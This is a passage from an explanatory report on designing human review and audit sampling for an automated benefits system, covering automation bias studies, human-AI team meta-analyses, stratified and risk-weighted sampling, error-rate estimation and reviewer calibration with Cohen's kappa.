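These figures probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones instead of with no suggestion. The radiologists might have found those 12 mammograms hard anyway. Sánchez also points out that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

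A more recent eye-tracking study includes the missing comparison. According to Sánchez, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a missing warning can be as misleading as a wrong one. Novak's file should therefore show the link to the tax record even when the software has not flagged it.

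Language models can have the same effect. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases with optional advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with serious errors deliberately planted in three cases, and they reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert. An earlier officer's note in a case file could therefore influence a reviewer about as much as the software does.

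One remedy is to have the person and the software judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with showing people the AI's advice, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. Separate judgement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

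Separate judgement was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate on average because the AI was right 77% of the time. Upholding a wrong refusal, however, is much worse than overturning a correct one. Suppose that wrongly refusing someone does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying someone. If the same differences held at the agency, separate judgement would reduce total harm only if the system were right about more than 92% of the refusals.

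It also takes more staff. The second person had to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. For 400 refusals a week at 30 minutes each, that adds 44 to 98 hours. Fifteen reviewers have 61 hours left after the work already planned, so the agency would have enough time only if ties arose in about 30% of cases or fewer. The comparison was also recalculated from past answers rather than tested in a live trial. A real tie-breaker would know that two earlier judgements had conflicted, and might decide differently.

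A cheaper version has one reviewer decide first and then see the output. Reviewers might then tend to stick to their first answer, as people who received advice did in data from Berger and colleagues. Those people kept a correct answer 80% of the time when the AI disagreed, and switched from a wrong answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right. This tendency lowers accuracy overall, but it may be worthwhile for refusals, since the agency mostly wants reviewers to hold on to a correct objection.

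Evidence from medicine complicates this a little. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. A handover is not the same as recording a first judgement, so the finding doesn't settle the question, but it suggests that the reviewer should eventually see both the AI's output and their own assessment.

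Hiding the outcome would achieve little at the agency, because every case in this queue is a refusal or a termination. It makes more sense to hide the software's answers to the questions that led to the outcome. Novak's reviewer could see her details and the tax record side by side and judge whether they belong to the same person before learning that the software had matched them. This would take about a minute, and the reviewer would be checking the step where the error arose.

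Deciding first might also keep reviewers in practice. Sánchez discusses a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. When working without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI became routine in their clinics and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

### Whether a person and software beat the better of the two

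In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), even though a reviewer who sees good advice should, in principle, do at least as well as the advice.

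The results depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single research team show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
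| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software. This is plausible, but the pooled data can't confirm it.

These experiments mostly predate the spread of language models, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on 171 comparisons, because few experiments also measured the AI alone. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

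Sánchez describes a trial of 50 doctors in which those who could use GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors with their usual resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Current models are much stronger, which probably widens the gap between assisted doctors and the model alone on written cases like these. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* is more positive, since most of the 140 studies it reviewed reported benefits for human-AI teams. But those studies usually relied on short-term measures of a single task, and it is easier for a team to improve on past results than to outperform the AI alone.

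The agency may still have reason to keep its reviewers when the software is more accurate on average. An accuracy score gives equal weight to a wrongful refusal and a small overpayment, which the agency does not consider equally serious. Reviewers can also obtain evidence that the software lacks, for instance by ringing Novak's bakery. If the case file offers only "confirm" and "overturn", they lose that advantage and have to decide from the same data as the software.

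### Explanations and confidence scores

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference, though designers often hope that explanations will help reviewers tell good outputs from bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to put less effort into explanations and confidence displays.

Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. Only ten had told participants the correct answer after each case (outcome feedback). With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), although the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). People may need to see an explanation turn out right or wrong a few times before they can use it. However, none of the papers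 varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

The 2026 analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues seems to disagree with the 2024 result, because it found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. Both findings could be true, because explanations may simply make people follow the AI more often. That would improve people's results wherever the AI is better than they are, without helping them spot its errors. Sánchez raises the same worry about explanations that a separate program generates after the prediction. These explanations only approximate what the model did, and different methods can explain one prediction in contradictory ways.

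*Beyond AI advice* also included 16 conditions in which the AI explained its advice, with about 50,000 further decisions. Separate judgement still did better in 11 of them and worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people could spot only 51% of the time by themselves. Adding explanations to the advice brought no improvement among expert dermatologists.

An explanation seems to help when the reviewer can check it with less effort than redoing the whole decision. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis for why AI has helped doctors find suspicious spots on images but not reason through complex diagnoses. A doctor can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. In Novak's case, the explanation "income exceeds the limit" is accurate but useless for finding the error, whereas "matched on surname, initial and year of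 birth" takes ten seconds to check.

The evidence for showing the AI's confidence is weaker still, even though the EDPS recommends it. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain statements barely changed overall accuracy. If the agency shows scores, it should show one next to each question that matters. A score of 71% next to "Same person" might have alerted Novak's reviewer to a problem that a single score for the whole claim could have hidden.

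A reviewer also can't tell from individual files how reliable the scores are. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals. Researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and had not recognised how poorly the system performed. The file could therefore state how often matches with a similar score have proved wrong, if the agency has counted them.

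### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

Laws often rely on human oversight to protect people from biased software. The largest experiment on whether this works comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, using a conventional prediction model.

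The researchers first had 528 members of the public solve sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for the sums or to lend to, and were paid according to how well the people they chose performed. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

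*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the peer-reviewed account by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the professionals were equally likely to follow the generic model or the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because the professionals still overrode the model in favour of the applicants they preferred.

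The professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Bankers with the generic model earned 109.8 points on average, about the same as those without AI (109.1), and would have earned 119.8 by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the problem algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The 119.8 may overstate the model's performance, since the researchers built the model from the same 528 people and didn't test it on a separate group. But the shift against women doesn't depend on that figure, and it shows that software can bias decisions even when people mostly ignore it.

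Gaube and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by Green and Chen, say that human oversight can introduce its own inaccuracies and biases. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five job candidates to interview, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Their choices tended to reproduce the AI's racial bias.

The simplest response is to leave gender and nationality out of the case file wherever the rule doesn't need them. The fair model in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignored both, but the professionals could still see them, so the experiment didn't test this remedy. The remedy would also be incomplete, because names and memberships can reveal the same information, as they did in the Washington experiment. Novak's reviewer needs her name to check the tax record, but someone who only checks the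 income calculation doesn't.

Even a perfect file on one case can't show whether the system refuses Italian applicants more often than equally qualified Germans. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. In interviews after the report's experiment, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software and said they generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An agency that wants reviewers to object to a biased pattern would therefore have to tell them explicitly.

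### Matching the design to the task

The best-supported design is a marker that directs a person to one spot they can check quickly. Besides the Swedish breast-screening trial, Sánchez cites a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, in which live AI markers raised the share of examinations that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Highlighting the tax number that doesn't match is similar, but nobody has shown that markers help people review benefit files as they help them read images.

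Separate judgement is well supported for questions with a few fixed answers, as long as people do clearly better than chance and the software is usually right. For open-ended questions, such as whether a claimant's hardship is exceptional, no way of presenting the software's view is as well supported. The agency could let officers decide those questions without a recommendation.

Dividing the work between the software and the reviewer is promising in both cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people and generative AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three such experiments and could not confirm a benefit. At the agency, the software would do the arithmetic and the reviewer would decide whether the records belong to the claimant.

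The agency can also test its design. It could randomly assign half of the refusals to a new file in which reviewers see the question "Is this the same person?" before they see the software's answer. Suppose that 16 of the 400 weekly decisions are wrong and that the new file raises the share of these that reviewers catch from 60% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the agency would need about 150 wrong decisions in each group, which would take 19 weeks to collect. It would also need an independent way to find out which decisions were wrong.

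## Sampling the decisions nobody reviewed

The agency can't work out how often its system is wrong from the errors its reviewers correct each week, because it deliberately sends them the cases where an error is more likely or more harmful. If 15% of the proposed refusals and terminations are wrong, the error rate among the 8,000 small adjustments could still be 1% or 10%. Where a confidence score determines which cases are reviewed, corrections may drop because the system has improved or because its errors have moved to high-scoring cases that nobody opens.

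The agency has to check a random sample of the decisions that passed without review. A random number generator picks the cases, and every case has a known chance of selection. Appeals alone would miss some errors, because people who receive too much money rarely appeal and someone who loses $6 a week may not notice.

American states have long done this for unemployment insurance. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state draws random samples of its payments and refusals every week, and trained investigators reconstruct each sampled claim. They reread the file and also seek information from claimants, employers and third parties.

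An organisation has to define errors before counting them. In *Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, O'Rourke (2025) reports that 97.45% of California's refusals for insufficient past wages in 2023 contained an error, but only 25.58% were improper, meaning that the worker was entitled to benefits. Most errors were mishandled checks of the worker's more recent wages, and a correct check usually wouldn't have changed the result. The benefits agency should count errors that change what a claimant receives separately from those that don't. The figures below cover only the first kind.

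### Ways to draw the sample

In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection. If the agency drew 460 of the 9,600 adjustments and reductions it makes each week, the share of errors in the sample would directly estimate the share among all 9,600. But only about 77 of the 460 would be reductions, which do more harm than small adjustments.

A stratified sample divides the decisions into groups and draws randomly within each. The agency's plan does this, with 300 adjustments and 160 reductions. It gives a separate error rate for each tier, and the agency can combine these rates by weighting each one by the size of its tier.

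In a risk-weighted sample, riskier cases have a higher chance of selection. Suppose a score marks 800 of the 8,000 adjustments as risky. The agency checks 100 of these (1 in 8) and 200 of the other 7,200 (1 in 36). Each error it finds among the risky cases represents 8 wrong decisions, and each error among the others represents 36. If the agency finds two errors in the risky group and one in the other, it estimates 2 × 8 + 1 × 36 = 52 wrong decisions, or 0.65% of the 8,000.

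This finds more errors per hour if the score is any good. If the score is poor, the estimate is still right on average but varies widely, because finding one more error among the 7,200 would raise it from 52 to 88. The agency must also give every case some chance of selection. If it leaves out high-confidence cases to save time, it learns nothing about errors in those cases.

A targeted sample consists of cases that somebody picked for a reason, such as every claim with a weekly payslip. It is usually the quickest way to find errors of a known kind, but it can't give an error rate for cases it doesn't target.

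A targeted search can find relevant documents that a random sample misses, as happened in a dispute over legal evidence. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers use keywords or AI to find them in huge collections. They can then run an elusion test, reading a random sample of the discarded documents to see how many relevant ones the search missed. In a 2023 patent case, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (FindLaw), one company sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found 2 relevant ones. The special master, appointed by the court to settle such disputes, estimated from this that the full discarded set of 662,502 contained about 530. A new search that included two people's names then found 28 more relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample.

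The special master thought this cast doubt on the elusion test, but the two results don't conflict, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 90% of the time. The sample gave a rough estimate of how many relevant documents remained (the exact 95% interval is about 70 to 2,000), and the targeted search found some of them. The agency needs random samples to measure its error rate and targeted ones to find the errors.

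Every random design also needs a complete list of decisions to draw from. For SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, the federal rules in eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* require that every household subject to review have an equal or known chance of selection, and they bar staff from swapping a selected household for another. Otherwise, auditors could replace claimants who are hard to reach, whose cases may well contain more errors. But the rules leave some cases off the list, including those of people who withdrew their application before a decision, so the samples won't reveal whether a confusing form drives eligible people to give up.

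### How many cases to check

If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, that figure has to be 5% or less, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number:

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
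| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The "rule of three" approximates the sample size needed by dividing 3 by the error rate. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues suggest it in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* for elusion tests that turn up nothing. (Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells document-review software.) If the agency finds no errors in a sample of 300 adjustments, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 1%. At 8,000 decisions a week, a 1% rate would still mean 80 wrong decisions.

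Finding a few errors leaves even more uncertainty. If 3 of the 300 adjustments are wrong, the best estimate is 1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 17 to 230 wrong adjustments a week. The agency shouldn't treat a change from three errors one week to five the next as evidence that the error rate has risen. If it pools four weeks and finds 12 errors in 1,200 cases, the interval narrows to about 0.5% to 1.7%.

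The usual formula for the number of cases n needed to estimate a rate p within a margin m is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m². If the error rate is about 1%, estimating it to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 cases, or five weeks of audits.

The sample can't reliably catch very rare errors. If the system gets 1 decision in 10,000 disastrously wrong, the agency would have to review nearly 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take almost two years at 300 a week. This is another reason for the severity floor.

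### Deciding whether to accept a batch

The U.S. military faced a similar problem when it had to test bullets during the Second World War. Testing a bullet used it up, so the military couldn't test them all, but testing none would have risked failures in battle. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the solution was to test a random sample from each batch and use the result to accept or reject the whole batch. The purpose is to make that decision, not to estimate the batch's quality.

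The agency could treat each week's adjustments as a batch, check 300 and accept the batch if no more than three are wrong. The chance of acceptance depends on the true error rate:

| True error rate | Chance that the agency accepts the week |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 3% | 2% |

This plan reliably catches a week with 3% errors, but it also rejects a third of the weeks at 1%. If 1% is acceptable, the agency should allow more errors or check more cases. It also has to decide what to do when it rejects a week. A factory can send rejected parts back to the supplier. For office records, *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes inspecting every item from the period and redoing the faulty ones. At ten minutes each, rechecking 8,000 adjustments would take 1,333 hours, so the agency would have to narrow the search to the kind of claim that went wrong. The system's halt criteria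 should determine whether a bad sample also stops the system.

Financial auditors use attribute sampling to test whether staff follow a control, such as a manager's approval of each invoice. They count the unapproved invoices in a sample, estimate the highest plausible rate of missing approvals, and compare it with the rate they can tolerate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of invoices lack approval, an auditor needs 59 randomly chosen invoices, all approved, as in the formula above. This test gives a missing approval on a $50 invoice the same weight as one on a $5 million invoice, so when the amount matters, auditors often make an invoice's chance of selection proportional to its value. A benefits agency could likewise make a decision's chance of review proportional to the size of the benefit reduction.

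### The error rate of the whole system

Suppose an expert panel rechecks a week's sampled adjustments and reductions, along with all 400 proposed refusals and terminations. The panel's verdicts are taken as true for now, although experts make mistakes too and the agency would have to correct for them. The results are invented, and the high-tier figure is much worse than the 16 in 400 assumed for the earlier case-file experiment:

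| Tier | Decisions | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 80 |
| Medium | 1,600 | 160 | 8 | 5% | 80 |
| High | 400 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 860 | 71 | | 220 |

The system's error rate is 220 in 10,000, or 2.2%. Equivalently, the agency multiplies each tier's error rate by that tier's share of all decisions and adds the results:

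0.80 × 1% + 0.16 × 5% + 0.04 × 15% = 2.2%

Dividing the 71 errors by the 860 checked cases gives a pooled error rate of 8.3%, nearly four times the weighted estimate of 2.2%. The high tier makes up 47% of the checked cases but only 4% of the decisions, so its 15% error rate dominates the pooled rate. The pooled rate also depends on how the agency allocates its audit hours. If the agency checked 600 adjustments instead of 300 and found 6 errors, the pooled rate would fall to 6.4% without any change in the system, while the weighted estimate would stay the same.

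The weighted estimate has a 95% interval of very roughly 1.2% to 3.2%. About three quarters of the variance comes from the low tier, where 300 sampled cases represent 8,000. The high tier adds none, because the panel checked every case. If the agency wants a more precise estimate of the overall rate, extra hours are best spent on the low tier.

The 2.2% is the error rate in the software's proposals, before reviewers corrected any of them. If reviewers had corrected 36 of the 60 wrong refusals and terminations, about 184 errors would have reached claimants, plus any correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturned.

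The table also shows that the routing sent only 60 of the estimated 220 errors, or 27%, to prior review. The other 160 were among the 9,600 decisions that passed, where the error rate was only 1.7%. Ahmadia and colleagues warn lawyers about the same problem. In their example, only 5% of the discarded documents are relevant, but the discarded pile is so large that the search has missed 45% of all the relevant documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that people have already reviewed as well as the discarded ones. The agency's panel should therefore also recheck some of the reviewers' decisions.

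The panel, too, should judge each case before it sees the system's answer. Ahmadia and colleagues advise a second reading, in which the checkers see the original classification wherever they disagreed with it and can change their minds. They should log every change. If the panel often drops its objections after seeing the system's answer, the agency should find out whether the panel is correcting its own mistakes or deferring to the software.

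The unemployment insurance data gives a real example of the same weighting. O'Rourke divides the 2023 refusals for insufficient wages into four groups by whether, and how, the state had reconsidered the claimant's wages. Where the state had not reconsidered them, 6.21% of the refusals were improper. The group with the highest rate, 56.05%, made up only 7.21% of these refusals. The national rate, weighted by group size, was 11.26%, while a plain average of the four rates would have been 20.5%.

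### Grants, refusals and small groups

Strydom argues that an audit should sample rejections more heavily because nobody else sees them. This is sensible as long as the agency weights the results, but the audit also has to include grants. A system could avoid every wrongful refusal by approving everyone, and an audit of refusals alone would find no errors. The system can also grant people too little money. The EDPS checklist calls for samples with both positive and negative outcomes, and the SNAP rules require separate samples of households that receive benefits and of denials, suspensions and terminations.

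However, SNAP's best-known statistic, the payment error rate, doesn't count benefits that a state wrongly denied altogether. USDA (2026) reported a national rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. States with rates of 6% or more will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of their residents' benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, explains that the rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so they can't cancel out. For example, a state that pays out $10 million, including $500,000 in overpayments, and underpays other households by $100,000 has a rate of 6%, not 4%.

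This gives states a financial reason to refuse doubtful claims, because wrongful payments raise the rate but wrongful refusals don't. It is hard to predict whether states will act on it. An agency that sets accuracy targets for its managers should count both kinds of error, or it may create the same incentive.

The penalties also rest on imprecise error rates. States review about 50,000 cases a year, or roughly 1,000 per state, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* notes that the 95% intervals around states' error rates are wider than most of the bands that determine what a state must pay. Chance in the sampling could therefore move a state from one band to another.

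Uncertainty is far greater for small groups. O'Rourke's table for Georgia gives an improper refusal rate of 33.63% for a group in which investigators checked only two cases. One error in two cases is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 99%. The two decimal places come from the weighting and don't indicate precision. The equivalent group in California had 12 cases and a rate of 81.01%, which is good evidence of a serious problem but too small a sample to estimate its size precisely.

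Suppose 160 of the agency's 8,000 weekly adjustments concern people who submit documents in a minority language. A weekly audit of 300 adjustments will include about six of them. Even if the system gets 10% of this group's decisions wrong, there is a 53% chance that the six cases contain no errors. At six a week, collecting 300 cases from the group would take about a year. The agency can instead make the group its own stratum and check 60 of its cases a week, which takes ten hours a week and yields 300 cases in five weeks. When the agency calculates the tier's overall error rate, it weights the group at 2%, its actual share of the tier.

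For very small groups, sampling saves little work. If a group receives only 200 decisions and two of them are wrong, the agency would have to check 155 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, so it may as well check them all.

### Sampling a fixed 10%

The EDPS checklist's example of a sample rate is 10% of the total, and lawyers have a similar custom. Ahmadia and colleagues report that teams commonly recheck 5% to 15% of the documents their reviewers have read. A percentage is easy to explain and easy to verify, but for large caseloads the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of cases checked. The share they make up hardly matters. With a 1% error rate, a 10% sample performs like this:

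| Decisions | Cases in a 10% sample | Chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5% |
| 500 | 50 | 39% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

A small office that checks 10% of its decisions would usually miss the problem, while a large one may check far more cases than it needs. For the agency's 1,600 reductions, 10% happens to be reasonable. For its 8,000 adjustments, 10% means 800 audits a week instead of 300, which would take 133 hours instead of 50. Finding 8 errors in 800 cases would give an interval of about 0.4% to 2.0%, compared with 0.2% to 2.9% for 3 errors in 300. The extra 83 hours would probably do more good elsewhere.

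The SNAP rules come closer to what the formulas imply. The standard minimum is 300 active cases a year for a state with a monthly caseload under 10,000 households. It rises to 2,400 at 60,000 households and stays there for larger caseloads. For denials, suspensions and terminations, the minimum rises from 150 to 800 and then also levels off.

The EDPS gives 10% only as an example, and its longer guidance recommends raising the rate when the risk is high or confidence is low. A percentage makes some sense as a way to correct errors, but checking 10% of cases at random should find only about 10% of the errors and leave the other 90% uncorrected.

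### Harm before the audit, and people outside the sample

The EDPS objects that sampling happens after the decision has taken effect, so the harm may already be done. It also objects that people outside the sample are left with errors that nobody notices and no immediate way to correct them. In the agency's low tier, the audit corrects the 3 errors it finds, and about 77 other people keep the wrong payment.

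Delaying a decision's effect can give the agency time to correct errors. The agency can change amounts until Friday's payment run, so if it audits a sample of reductions earlier in the week, it can fix the errors it finds before those claimants lose money. The sampled claims then get prior review, and the agency can also hold back the rest of a bad batch. Decisions made on a Thursday leave too little time for this, so the agency would have to postpone them by a week. That would overpay claimants for another week when their reductions are correct, as about 1,520 of the 1,600 are. Delaying increases makes no sense, because claimants would wait longer for the extra money.

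People outside the sample can appeal, at least in principle, and the EDPS checklist asks for an appeals process that is accessible and easy to use. But appeals take time. O'Rourke describes a laid-off worker who has to find money for rent, electricity and food while waiting for the agency to reverse a wrongful refusal.

Reopening similar cases does the most for people outside the sample. When the panel finds an error, somebody traces its cause and searches all recent decisions for the same error. Suppose one of the three wrong adjustments happened because the software read a weekly payslip as a monthly one. The agency can list every claim with a weekly payslip, recheck those claims and repay everyone it underpaid. USDA notes that states must by law reimburse households for underpayments, but an audit of 1,000 cases can identify only the underpaid households in that sample unless the state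 looks for others with the same problem.

This works better for software than for human decisions, because a program tends to repeat its mistakes. Staff still need to be able to search records by cause, such as the document type, policy version and model version behind each decision. It won't find an error with a one-off cause, such as a smudge on a single payslip. Outside the sample, the claimant is the only person likely to notice that kind of error, so even the letter about a $6 change should state the income figure the software used.

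## Training and testing reviewers

The audit estimates so far assumed that the expert panel's verdicts were correct. But panel members and reviewers miss errors, and two of them can interpret the same claim differently. Reviewer calibration means testing and training reviewers so that they apply the same standard and the agency knows their error rates.

### Reaching a common standard

Calibrating reviewers starts with written criteria they can apply to a file. With the rule "Reject the match if the tax number differs, even if the name and year of birth agree", a reviewer could have settled Ana Novak's case in seconds, whereas "Check that the tax record belongs to the claimant" is too vague. Reviewers also need worked examples that explain the reasoning for each answer, including some files that look wrong but are correct and some that are borderline.

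The EDPS recommends that training include cases where the system failed, and cites research where seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. It also suggests telling reviewers which kind of mistake matters more. In breast screening that is a missed cancer, while a bank may worry more about blocking a legitimate payment.

In blind double review, two reviewers judge the same files without seeing each other's answers. In a sequential check, the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and confirms or challenges it. This can catch mistakes, but it is a poor test of whether the two share a standard, because the second may go along with the first.

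Disagreements between reviewers can show whether a reviewer needs practice or a criterion needs clarifying. Suppose two reviewers disagree about a tax record that has the claimant's full name and date of birth but no tax number. If one of them overlooked the date of birth, that person needs practice. If both saw it but differ on whether it is enough, the criterion has a gap, and someone with authority over the policy should fill it. If the claim is live, reviewers should escalate it so that it gets an answer in the meantime. Some questions, such as whether hardship is exceptional, deliberately leave room for judgement, and forcing reviewers to give identical answers to these could make decisions worse.

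As with the risk ratings, reviewers should write down their answers before they meet, and the agency should use those original answers in its statistics. After the criteria are revised, reviewers need new files because they already know the answers to the old ones. The agency should also date each version of the criteria so that it can find earlier decisions that the new wording would change. According to the EDPS checklist, a software update can also make previous training obsolete.

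### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers at the invented agency each judge the same 100 proposed decisions. "Reject" here means rejecting the software's decision, not the claim:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 80 | 6 |
| First reviewer rejects | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 88 cases. But each of them approves 86% of the time, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. Both would approve in 0.86 × 0.86 = 74.0% of cases and both would reject in 0.14 × 0.14 = 2.0%, which makes 75.9% before rounding. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers actually achieve:

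κ = (0.88 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The same 88% agreement can give very different values:

| Both approve | Both reject | Disagree | Kappa | When one rejects, how often the other does too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 44 | 12 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 80 | 8 | 12 | 0.50 | 57% |
| 87 | 1 | 12 | 0.08 | 14% |

Kappa can fall even when reviewers' skill hasn't changed. When they overturn fewer decisions, they agree more often by chance, which leaves less room to improve on chance. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong decisions and overturn 2% of correct ones, and they make their mistakes independently. If 15% of decisions are wrong, they agree 89% of the time and kappa is 0.45. If 1% are wrong, they agree 96% of the time and kappa is 0.13. A manager who compared kappa for the team that reviews refusals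 and the team that audits small adjustments could easily conclude that the second team was worse, even if both were equally skilled.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found a similar pattern among 51 airport screeners who rated test images for visual defects. After an hour of illustrated instruction and six practice images, the screeners agreed well on misplaced objects (0.85 on a related scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on distortion, which hardly any of them reported, was 0.04.

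Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that calculates chance agreement differently and stays high when one answer dominates. It is 0.84 for the agency's 100 cases and 0.86 for the bottom row of the table. That stability is a drawback here because the reviewers in the bottom row hardly ever reject the same case. The raw counts and specific agreement, shown in the table's last column, are probably more useful to the agency.

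These figures don't measure accuracy. Exactly one reviewer is wrong in each of the 12 disagreements, so their average accuracy can be at most 94%. It could be much lower, because both could be wrong in all 88 cases where they agree, for example if their criteria use an outdated income limit. To measure accuracy, the agency needs cases with known answers.

Very high agreement can also be a sign that two sets of labels are not independent. In a study of AI reviewers described below, the researchers discarded one set of labels because its kappa with another set was 0.99.

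### Telling ability from strictness

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a reviewer when errors are rare. If 1% of decisions are wrong, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 2% of correct decisions is right only 97.6% of the time.

Signal detection theory deals with this by measuring two things separately. It assumes that every file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Correct decisions produce a bell curve of low suspicion, and wrong ones produce a bell curve of the same width further up. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to reject, measured from the midpoint between the curves. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas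 for people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrong-overturn rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(wrong-overturn rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.02) is −2.054. For the agency's reviewers, d′ is 2.31 and c is 0.90. The positive criterion means they reject only when they are quite suspicious.

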